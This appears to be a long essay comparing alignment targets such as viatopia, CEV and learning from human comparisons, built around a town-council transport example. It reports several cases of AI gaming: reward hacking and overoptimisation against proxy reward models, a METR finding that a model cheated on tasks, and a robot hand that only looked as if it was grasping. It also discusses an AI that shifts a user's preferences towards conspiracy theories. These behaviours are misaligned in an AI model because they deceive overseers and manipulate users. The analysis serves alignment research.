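In an essay published by Forethought, MacAskill proposes that we aim for "viatopia" rather than describe the best future now and head for it. He defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He believes we need a positive vision of life after superintelligence, because market forces and rivalry between countries are unlikely to lead anywhere close to the best outcome. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* explains that viatopia is a temporary state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, and that we don't have to know in advance what that future looks like.

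This is close to Barrett's idea of a progressive society, and it takes Rawls and Simmons's objection seriously without accepting their remedy. We would judge a state of society by both how good it is to live in and what it leads to. Someone who knows about the bridge can then prefer the town with the tram to the town with bus lanes, without any idea of the perfect transport system.

A society needs to avoid terrible futures as well as keep good ones reachable. Suppose one state could lead to a score of 20 or −50, with equal chances, while another is sure to lead to 12. The first could turn out better, but its average score is −15. To count as "on track", a society needs to be able to steer towards good futures and away from terrible ones. That depends on whether its people can recognise their mistakes, whether those who notice them have the power to correct them, and whether anyone can seize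 control before they do.

An AI could learn to make these comparisons from an overseer who rewards steps that improve future prospects, as in MONA. The overseer would have to predict which options each step would close off. If residents had compared only finished transport plans, their comparisons would give the AI very little evidence about this. The council could collect such evidence by asking engineers, before each project, what it would prevent the town from building later.

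## Whether learned comparisons hold for unfamiliar outcomes

An AI that learns from residents' comparisons of transport plans will sooner or later have to score a plan unlike any they have compared. Suppose residents have compared hundreds of bus, tram and cycling plans, and the AI is now considering a network of driverless pods. Its reward model will score the pods, because it scores any plan it is given. But comparisons between buses and trams may provide very little evidence about whether that score is right.

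### Why a good fit is not enough

A reward model can predict people's choices by relying on something that merely accompanies what they want. If the longer plans in the sample were also the better researched ones, a model that rewards length will predict residents' votes well. It will still reward length when the AI submits a 900-page plan full of padding. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls this a "reward-model generalization gap", meaning that the model predicts preferences less well for the answers an AI writes after training than for the answers people originally compared. The same problem affects robots. According to *GIFT* (2026), a reward learned from human input may give arbitrary values to situations the training data did not cover.

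Training makes this problem worse by steering the AI towards such plans. It favours whatever scores highest, and a plan can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder the AI searches, the more overrated plans it finds. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this happens. Suppose the council's AI writes three kinds of plan, and the reward model scores each plan as 0.6 times its true value plus 0.4 times its visual polish.

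| Kind of plan | Share at the start | True value | Polish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 49% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Glossy brochure | 2% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |

The score looks reliable at first, because it ranks sound plans above mediocre ones and the AI rarely writes a brochure. Training then multiplies each kind's share by exp(score/*λ*) and rescales the shares to total 100%. A smaller *λ* means harder optimisation. At *λ* = 0.1, sound plans replace most of the mediocre ones and the average true value rises from 0.74 to 0.82. At *λ* = 0.02, brochures make up 86% of the plans and the average true value falls to 0.47. The average score rises from 0.45 before training to 0.53 at *λ* = 0.1 and 0.63 at *λ* = 0.02, so someone who watched only the score would see steady progress.

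Not every error has this effect. If the reward model overrated every plan by the same amount, its ranking would still be perfect and optimisation would do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to argue that true quality need not rise and then fall when the score is imperfect. It cites an analysis in which quality can also improve throughout, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. The result depends largely on whether the errors favour the kinds of answer that optimisation produces.

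### The gold-model experiments

Measuring the rise and fall with real people would take a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judgement with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

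One way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. A larger *n* means more optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the starting model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as they come apart. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gold score fits

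*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *a* describes how quickly the answers improve at first and *b* how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. With the illustrative values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, and a proxy score that rises by 1 for each unit of *d*, the two scores come apart like this.

| Distance *d* | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
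| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The true score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* = 5. By *d* = 10 all the gains are gone, although the proxy score is higher than at any smaller *d*. The real experiments covered a shorter range, reaching a *d* of about 3.2 at 60,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000 well.

The fall was slower with larger proxies and more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve with a different formula, *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*).

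Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers outside the range of the training data, where a feature such as length is no longer correlated with quality. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, answers that score 10 points above the mean will on average be only 5 points better, but higher-scoring answers will still tend to be better.

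Their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the formulas might break down once models could. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. Its estimate of the length of software task the model could complete half the time therefore depended on how it counted cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

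### How much optimisation a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much more optimisation extra comparisons make safe. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the allowed divergence from the starting model, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

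√min(log *M*, *K*)

Part of the proof rests on the fact that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. The AI learns nothing about the rest from the data, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2*M*. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of many random answers improves very slowly as their number grows. With 1,000 comparisons the ceiling is about 3.9 standard deviations above the average answer, and with a million it is about 5.4, even if every answer compared is relevant to the new request. The safe divergence also grows only with the logarithm of *M*, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million does not quite double it.

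Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had them choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable score, while a straight line in *M* explained 57%. The pattern held when they added random noise that reversed a third of the gold model's comparisons. A curve based on log *M* fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well as √log *M*, but either would mean sharply diminishing returns.

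This weakens the hope that enough comparisons will cover the unfamiliar cases. But the theory assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another, which is too pessimistic if values have some structure. For example, someone who knows that residents hate waiting in the rain can predict part of their verdict on driverless pods. The theory also assumes that researchers choose the pairs without knowing which answers are good, so it does not cover an AI that works out what to ask next.

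A learned judge's accuracy on new cases depends partly on how it works. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) studied "critics", models that estimate during training how well an AI's attempt at a problem will turn out. On familiar kinds of problem, a critic that generates text was only modestly more accurate than one that directly outputs a number, but on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition it made less than half the error. A reward model that generates text might also judge unfamiliar plans more accurately. However, mathematical problems have right answers to check the critic against, so the result does not show that generating text would help with questions about what people value.

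Training without a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation in RLHF, in methods that train directly on preferences, and in methods that select among finished answers.

### Asking again where the system now operates

People who think comparisons are enough can reply that the council can keep collecting them. If the AI starts to write brochures, the council can show some to residents, who will vote against them. The engineers will then refit the reward model and train the AI against the corrected version. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports this in theory by showing that comparisons of text closer to what the trained model now writes can reduce the mismatch.

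In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model in place of human judges. In each round, the latest language model wrote new pairs of answers to 1,000 requests, and the gold model compared them. After one round, hard optimisation pushed the gold score below that of the starting model. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even when optimisation moved the language model far from the starting model. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best. But most methods gained little after the third round, and none of those tested eliminated over-optimisation entirely.

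Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning may explain why the gains shrink. If *k* rounds each cover an equal share of the distance *d*, and *a* and *b* stay the same, the true score is *bd* ln *k* higher than with one round. The second round therefore adds 0.69*bd*, the third 0.41*bd* and the fourth 0.29*bd*.

The starting point of each round also matters. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning to the original language model each time and training it against the improved reward model. When they continued from the latest model instead, it often failed to recover from over-optimising earlier reward models, even though the new one was better.

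Choosing carefully which answers to compare can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. For each request, the language model generated 16 answers, and the algorithm selected the pair whose predicted ranking varied most across 100 slightly different versions of the reward model. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but they extrapolated that figure far beyond their data. A simulator based on another language model also both supplied the comparisons and judged the results, so the study shows that the method learned the simulator's preferences efficiently, but it may not do the same for people's.

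Keeping comparisons up to date requires continued judging. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that frequent questions to a human or automated judge can make training much more expensive. The researchers instead generated a batch of answers in advance, which is cheaper, but the comparisons start to go out of date as soon as training resumes.

Asking people again can't correct a permanent mistake. Residents can reject a brochure after seeing it, but if the AI has already demolished the old tram depot, their objections won't bring it back. The council can ask them to compare descriptions or simulations before anyone acts, just as an overseer in MONA approves a step before its consequences arrive. But people are then judging a forecast, and they will approve a bad plan if the forecast omits its flaws.

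Learned comparisons also fail when people can't tell good results from bad ones. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people watching preferred what looked like a successful grasp, so more of their comparisons would have reinforced the behavior. Gao and colleagues' experiments couldn't detect this kind of error, because they treated the gold model's scores as the truth. People's judgments can differ from what they want, and a model that predicted those judgments perfectly would reproduce the difference.

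People can often judge what they could not produce, which gives some reason for optimism. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that checking a proof or a program is often much easier than writing one. Similarly, residents can check a timetable for missed connections, but it is much harder for them to check a plan whose main effects will appear in forty years. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people as AI systems' answers grow more complex. They suggest that an AI could help, for example by giving a reason for preferring one answer and having a person check that reason.

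### Staying near known ground

Developers can also reduce the risk by limiting how far training moves the AI from its starting point. They usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from that starting point. In the brochure example, a strong penalty would have stopped training at an average true value of about 0.82.

Penalizing the AI for moving away from its starting point limits improvement as well as risk. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early, since it did not make the answers any better at a given distance from the starting point. The penalty also holds the AI back if its starting point is poor. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), a study of automatic replies to online customer reviews, loosened the limit because the old replies in the data were not very good, and staying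 close to them would have made the new ones worse than they could be. A council that had only run bad bus services would have the same problem if its AI had to stay close to them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more general case for limits. They study an AI that pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes, such as a score fitted to people's comparisons, in a complex world. Under the conditions they set out, a sufficiently capable AI will tend to cause a catastrophe, because making the objective safe would require an impractical amount of information from the designers. The danger comes from the AI's competence, since a robot with random settings would just fall over, but a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world to suit it. They also prove that limiting capability to the right degree both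 avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

Their result supports setting limits, but the council can't work out from it where to set them. The divergence measures how much the probabilities of the AI's answers have changed, which can be very different from how much the world will change. Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-aimed change could greatly alter behaviour while using little of the allowed divergence. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a possible example from legal reasoning. Between the 15th and 45th steps of training, the model's average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The divergence at the 45th step was only about 0.007. The test set is small, and the reward may not have been learned from human comparisons, but the result suggests that staying close to the starting model is not always enough.

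Limits are also weak protection against rare, permanent mistakes. Best-of-*n* sampling can make an answer up to *n* times as likely. Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of recommending that the council demolish the depot, and the reward model scores that recommendation above all others. If the AI picks the best of 1,000 answers, the chance rises to about one in a thousand. Over 1,000 such decisions, the AI would have about a 63% chance of recommending demolition at least once. A better rule would limit the actions themselves, for instance by letting the AI redraw timetables but not demolish anything. The council would then need to know in advance which actions are irreversible, and unfamiliar actions may be the hardest to classify.

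If people can't judge the results, they also can't tell whether the limit is too loose. They could keep the limit very tight, but then the AI would be of little use for the ambitious tasks that raised the problem.

### Acting cautiously under uncertainty

The AI could also account for its uncertainty. Suppose three reward models fit residents' comparisons equally well. They give the tram plan scores of 6, 7 and 8, and the driverless pods 15, 12 and −6. Both plans average 7, but the pods' scores vary far more between models. An AI that ranked plans by their lowest score would choose the tram.

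Wolf and colleagues tested a version of this rule, using the reward models from successive rounds. It worked much better with larger reward models, and by the fourth round it did nearly as well as training one model on all the comparisons. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) goes further and trains an AI against all rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. Someone still has to decide how strong that correlation is. Comparisons of familiar plans can show how well the score tracks residents' wishes for those plans, but the AI needs an estimate for unfamiliar ones.

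A cautious AI may reject the pods even if they are the better plan. If it always assumes the worst about unfamiliar options, it will keep recommending trams, and residents will never supply the comparisons that could prove it wrong. The method of Asghari and colleagues instead treats disagreement as a sign that a question is worth asking. The AI can use disagreement in both ways if it asks residents about the pods but does not build them until they answer.

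Caution is most valuable when an action can't be undone, because the AI can refuse anything that one of its models scores as a disaster. But sometimes the effects of waiting can't be undone either. If an old bridge might collapse, and the only repair would destroy a rare habitat, the AI could find that both repairing and waiting have an unacceptable worst case. It would then have to compare how likely and how bad the two losses are, which is what it was unsure about.

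Using disagreement among reward models to detect uncertainty works badly when all the models make the same mistake. If residents didn't know about the diesel fumes when they voted, every reward model that fits their votes could give the diesel buses a high score. The models would then agree, so nothing would prompt the AI to be careful. Asking people to settle the uncertain cases wouldn't help, because these cases would not look uncertain.

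### What CEV has to extrapolate

An AI that follows CEV can go wrong in unfamiliar cases, just as a reward model can. CEV does seem to have an advantage, since its standard is what people would want if they understood the outcome, and an idealised judge would know about the fumes. But the AI can't consult that judge, so it has to predict the verdict from what it can learn about people now, and the prediction may be wrong.

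| | Learning from comparisons | CEV |
|---|---|---|
| Whose verdict the AI predicts | People as they are, or after a briefing | People after much more knowledge, thought and discussion |
| What the verdict is about | Unfamiliar outcomes | The same unfamiliar outcomes |
| Evidence | Verdicts on familiar outcomes | The same verdicts, and how people change their minds |
| How to check a prediction | Ask people about some of the new outcomes | Inform people and ask again, which tests only the first steps |

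CEV therefore has to extrapolate both from familiar outcomes to unfamiliar ones and from present people to very different people. An error in predicting someone's early changes would affect every later step, much as a small bias builds up along a chain of comparisons.

Even so, a little idealisation can make prediction easier. Residents' first reactions to driverless pods might depend on a film they saw last week or on what the council calls them. Their verdict after a good briefing would depend more on waiting times, cost and safety, which they already care about and which the AI can estimate from the engineering. The AI can also easily predict that parents who learn about the fumes will want the buses moved. In both cases it only has to combine a fact with a concern that people have today. It can't rely on this method to predict what the same parents would value after a thousand years of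 reflection, because their concerns might have changed.

The comparativist also can't always avoid idealising the judge. Someone has to explain an outcome that residents have never imagined before they can vote on it, and different explanations may produce different votes. If the council asks for the verdict residents would give once they understood the pods, it has adopted a modest idealised judge. Without a standard like this, the AI may have no fact about residents' preferences to predict.

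Defenders of CEV could argue that a very capable AI would predict people extremely well. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use, the AI can learn everything about the world, but its objective stays fixed. CEV instead directs the AI towards people's minds, which are part of the world, so the AI could learn more about its goal as it learned more about people. This is an advantage over a score that the designers fit once and never update, though a system that keeps learning from people's comparisons shares much of it. CEV also gets the benefit only if the builders correctly specify which changes to people count as knowing more or thinking better, because otherwise a more capable AI will more accurately predict the judgments of the wrong idealized people.

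Goodhart's law also applies to predictions of what idealised humanity would like. If the AI searches billions of possible futures for the one it predicts idealised humanity would like best, it will tend to find futures it overrates. Yudkowsky's proposal offers some protection by making the AI more cautious when "spread" (uncertainty) or "distance" (how hard a wish is to explain) is large. These checks work much like caution and limits for a reward model, and they have similar drawbacks. They would restrict the AI most on the unfamiliar outcomes for which people wanted an idealised judge.

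CEV has no full equivalent of asking people again. Residents who have ridden in a pod can say so if a reward model overrated it, but if the AI is wrong about what humanity would conclude after long reflection, no one can contradict it, because no one will have done the reflecting. The council could still test the early part of the extrapolation by having the AI predict how a citizens' panel will vote after a month of study, then holding the panel and comparing the results. If the AI predicted the panel's changes of mind well on many different questions, the council would have good reason to trust its predictions about a month of study, but much less reason to trust its predictions about a century of study.

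## Whether reflection has a single endpoint to specify

An AI could predict very well how people change their minds and still be unable to say what they would conclude after a century of study, because more than one conclusion may be possible. Suppose a citizens' panel hears from doctors on Monday and taxi drivers on Tuesday, then votes for a car-free city centre. It might have voted against the plan if the drivers had spoken first.

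Ranking outcomes by what people would think after ideal reflection works only if that reflection reaches a stable conclusion. The conclusion also cannot depend on accidents such as the order in which people speak. If the judge is a whole population, its members' conclusions must agree enough to act on.

### How two arguments can lead one person to two conclusions

Imagine a resident who rates her support for the car-free centre at 5 out of 10 and is about to hear two arguments.

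One argument is that children can't drive or vote, so the town owes them streets they can use alone. This argument adds 2 points to the support of anyone at 4 or above. People below 4 see cars as part of ordinary family life and find the argument sentimental.

The other argument is that a majority shouldn't take away something drivers have built their lives around. It lowers the score of anyone at 6 or below by 2 points. People above 6 have come to see driving in town as a harm to others, so they don't think drivers are losing anything they had a right to.

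| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, then drivers | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Drivers, then children | 5 | 3 | 3 |

In both cases she has heard everything, can explain what is wrong with the argument she rejected, and won't be moved by hearing it again. A rule that lets her reflect until nothing more would change her mind accepts 7 and 3 equally.

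The order matters because the first argument changes how she judges the second. If each argument moved her by 2 points whatever she already thought, she would finish at 5 in either order. Plain facts often work more like this. Someone who learns about the diesel fumes and the price of the tram will usually end up with the same view whichever they learn first. Adding knowledge is therefore safer than adding reflection about what matters.

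An AI could remove the problem by making her judge both arguments from her starting view. Both would then persuade her, and she would stay at 5. But this rule gives her starting view a special status, and someone who thinks a good argument should change how we hear the next one would reject the rule. Averaging the two results also gives 5, a view that neither version of her holds.

### What happens when philosophers reflect

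If careful reflection stopped the order of cases from influencing people's judgments about them, professional philosophers should be influenced less than other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by giving hypothetical cases in different orders to philosophers, other academics and non-academics. The cases raised three familiar questions: whether it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, whether it is worse to cause harm than to allow it, and whether bad luck makes a person more blameworthy. Order influenced all three groups about equally.

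The order of the cases also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is the more worrying result for anyone who relies on long reflection, because if someone reaches a verdict partly by accident and then adopts a principle that fits it, the accident will influence their verdict in every later case the principle covers.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested responses to the trolley problem, which asks whether someone may kill one person to save several from a runaway trolley. They also used a version of a puzzle about wording. In the original, a disease threatens 600 people, and one programme will certainly save 200 of them. People tend to like this programme less when they read that 400 will die, although the outcome is the same.

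The philosophers were as easily swayed by order and wording as other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case did not reduce the effects. *Philosophy professors fail on basic philosophy problems*, a forum post that quotes the study, adds that 94% of the philosophers had PhDs and that no level of expertise affected judgements of specific cases. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the findings about order.

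These experiments are strong evidence that training and a short pause don't remove order effects. They are much weaker evidence about the reflection described in CEV, which would last far longer and include an explanation of these effects. A philosopher who knew about the effects could consider each case in both orders. Many people also feel torn about these puzzles, and nothing in the results suggests that a different order of cases would make philosophers approve of slavery. Still, a defender of CEV who expects long reflection to cancel out such effects needs some evidence that it does, which these experiments don't provide.

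### Choosing how to reflect

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a correct way to reflect exists to be discovered. He had been sympathetic to the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. This view works well for simple factual mistakes, such as Fred's wrong guess about which box held the diamond in Yudkowsky's example.

Most of what people want from reflection is harder to specify. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now thinks the novel would brainwash her, but after reading it she would say it had shown her a better way to live. What is valuable for her depends on whether her idealised self has read the novel, and no further fact about the world seems to determine whether it should.

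Giving the judge all the facts helps less than one might expect. If the facts we have now can't tell us what to want for its own sake, the remaining facts probably can't either. A person who knew everything would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines instead of happy puppies, and who can't explain why to the present Carlsmith. It is hard to say whether this version of him has seen something precious or gone wrong.

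Some theories require full experience as well as full information. To judge the car-free centre by this standard, a resident would need to know what it is like to grow up in a town where nobody has ever driven, and also what it is like to depend on a car from the age of 17. Nobody can learn both in one life, because the memory of driving would change how the car-free childhood felt. A defender of these theories could imagine her living each life without memories of the other and then having both sets of memories restored. But somebody would have to choose which memories to restore first, and the resident's example shows why the order might matter.

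The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how many different roles idealisation can play in such theories. This matters here because the novel and the giant brain are much less of a problem for someone who treats the idealised verdict as expert advice than for someone who thinks it *makes* an outcome better.

Yudkowsky's answer to how people should reflect is to extrapolate them in the way they would wish. Carlsmith finds problems with this kind of answer whether the wishes are people's present ones or their idealised ones. If present wishes choose the method, they may conflict, and some people would choose a method that protected their favourite beliefs from being questioned. If idealised wishes choose it, we already need a method to work out what those wishes are. Requiring only that people approve of a method after it has been applied to them is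 far too weak a test, since a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

There is also no obvious place to stop checking. Suppose ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and another ten check every step. A hundred copies could check more carefully, and someone could then check that hundred's work.

One response is to improve the judge in small steps, with the person approving each step before the next. The council could give residents the traffic forecasts, then ask them what else they want to know. Carlsmith thinks this approach is reasonable. It doesn't guarantee a single result, since the resident in the example would have approved each step on both of her paths.

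Another response is to bet that all good methods of reflection lead to the same conclusion. This makes sense for someone with no firm views, who would lose a lot by ignoring the methods if they agree and may lose nothing by following one if they don't. But someone who already cares deeply about, say, preventing suffering could lose a great deal by following a method that might arbitrarily remove that concern.

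Reflection may have many endpoints, and the most useful response for an AI designer is to look for what they share. Carlsmith notes that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to devote the world to eating bricks. The resident who ends at 7 and the one who ends at 3 would both keep diesel buses away from the school. An AI could simulate reflection with the arguments presented in many different orders, and act only on verdicts reached in nearly all of them. This produces a partial ranking, because it leaves the car-free centre undecided. The designers would still have to exclude brainwashing from the acceptable methods, but they wouldn't have to find the one correct method.

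Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are candidate advisers, and that a person has to choose which to listen to. He thinks some of these choices partly create the person's values. If he is right, an AI that announced the result of someone's reflection in advance would be making a choice that was that person's to make.

### Whether different people would agree

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) argues that much work on AI alignment assumes an "Axiom of Rational Convergence". Under this axiom, rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. The paper gives CEV as an example. It compares the axiom to Euclid's claim about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different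 but equally consistent geometry, and asks what AI safety would look like without the axiom.

Leibo and colleagues drop the assumption that reflection has a single endpoint because many disagreements survive more education, more information and more time to think. Christians believe that each person has a soul, for example, and Buddhists deny it. Some people think fairness means equal shares, while others think it means giving more to those who need more or work harder. Leibo and colleagues object to treating such differences as errors that better reasoning would remove.

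This evidence counts against expecting agreement soon. It can't show what would happen under ideal conditions, because nobody has ever reflected under them. More importantly, CEV doesn't need the full axiom. If people's extrapolated wishes about souls and fairness conflicted, the AI would leave those matters alone, so disagreement makes CEV less useful but not more dangerous.

They also object that CEV gives people's idealised wishes priority over what they say now, and this is harder to answer. Suppose every resident would support the car-free centre after long reflection, but half oppose it today. The extrapolated wishes agree, so the AI has some reason to override people who sincerely object. Yudkowsky's limit on wishes that are hard to explain to the people concerned would restrain the AI, but Leibo and colleagues would say that the residents' objection should count for its own sake.

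Leibo and colleagues weaken their case by also rejecting, in important ways, the distinction between fact and opinion. They say that the things we ordinarily call facts depend on standards of evidence that vary between cultures. Standards do vary, but they don't determine whether diesel fumes give children asthma. Leibo and colleagues themselves later separate disagreements that better information might resolve from disagreements between incompatible values, and their argument needs only the second kind.

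Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion to *No Easy Eutopia*, examines how much agreement to expect if people had advanced AI to help them reflect. People now agree that health and wealth are good, but this may be because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants will both support a new hospital. With far greater powers, the person who values pleasure might design lives of undifferentiated bliss, which the other would regard as nearly worthless.

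The essay compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot and go 10 metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. In a simple model, how far apart they end up depends on whether they are pulled back towards a common point. Suppose two people start with the same view and take random steps along a line, each with a typical size of 1. The typical gap between them will be about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. If they also move a tenth of the way back towards a common point at each step, the typical gap never grows beyond about 3.2.

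The disagreement about CEV is therefore largely about whether anything makes people's values converge. Learning the facts can do this where moral disagreements rest on factual ones, and discussion might too. Forethought thinks neither is strong enough to bring people to exactly the same view. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant, including experiences no human has had.

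If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, reflection could lead people to the same beliefs about them. People might still not want to act on those beliefs, because the truth could seem alien or demand too much. If there are no such facts, people's values after reflection will be closer to what already motivates them, but people will have less reason to end up with the same values. This argument against a single endpoint is persuasive about fine details, but it leaves plenty of room for agreement on coarse questions, such as whether to let everyone die, where CEV would act most readily.

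### Living with several endpoints

People who never agree can still trade. Suppose most people would be satisfied if the Milky Way became a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia, while a minority wants to create as many happy lives as possible. The minority could take all the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Partly because of the prospect of such trades, MacAskill now thinks that, if humanity survives, its future will achieve on average 5% to 10% of its potential value. He previously put this at less than 1%.

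Trade needs only comparisons, since each group only has to know whether the deal is better than what it would get otherwise. A small disagreement can be harder to bargain over than a large one. Two people who both want to devote the world to worship, but of different gods, have little to offer each other. Either might do better trading with an environmentalist, who wants something else entirely. Bargaining also allows threats. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from a group that does. Forethought warns that if people carried out even a small share of such threats, much of the value of the future could be lost.

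Leibo and colleagues offer a different way to live with disagreement. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of a patchwork quilt, in which communities keep their own values but are held together by courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. They want AI systems to take account of the setting they work in, follow rules that communities help shape, and keep adjusting to people's approval and disapproval. Users, developers, regulators and others would share authority over the systems. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would then be unacceptable from a technical support assistant, but neither assistant would have the wrong values.

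For the council, this might mean letting each neighbourhood decide about its own streets and sending disputes about the bridge to an elected committee. Nobody would have to say what the residents would all want in the end, but the council would still need a way to tell whether the arrangement was good. An earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that a shared sense of what is appropriate can also stabilise bad behaviour. A caste system can keep the peace for centuries, and calling it worse than a more equal society requires a standard besides stability.

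In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) adopt similar principles but want AI systems to do more than avoid harm. They describe good patterns of behaviour as "attractors", states that a system tends to move towards and then stay in. They allow for several attractors, suited to different contexts, and do not want AI systems to impose any single idea of the good life. An AI could encourage someone to practise the piano if that person had asked for help sticking to long-term goals, but it shouldn't decide for them that music is better than television.

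This is an attractive way to use ideals as targets without requiring everyone to share one, but it depends heavily on consent. Laukkonen and colleagues want people to write their own account of flourishing, but an AI that talks to someone every day may influence what they write.

### When an AI changes the preferences it learns from

People who favour comparisons need to do more than claim that reflection is unstable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman measured people's judgements of particular cases, which are much like the answers a system collects when it learns from comparisons. Their results therefore apply at least as directly to present judgements as to the endpoint of reflection.

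Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research on how people form preferences. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. Their answers also change with the order of the questions, and with whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that people often put a preference together when asked for it. They also describe preferences as layered, so the same person can want a cigarette, plan to quit smoking and value health. A comparison may record any of these layers, depending on the question.

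Researchers can deal with some of this by varying the order and wording and seeing which verdicts hold. A system that gains from changing the answers is harder to deal with. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a mathematical model in which an AI's actions can change both the world and how a person evaluates it.

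In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob starts out hating this and scores it −100. Seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it +100. Suppose the AI has ten chances to show it to him, and that leaving him alone is worth 0 to the original Bob. If each step counts as Bob sees it at the time, the total is

−100 + 9 × 100 = 800

so the AI changes Bob. If every step counts as the original Bob would see it, the total is −1,000 and the AI leaves him alone. The comparisons don't say which Bob to listen to.

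Always listening to the original person is not safe. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and help keep him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on the present preferences of someone who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if the person would otherwise have come to question them.

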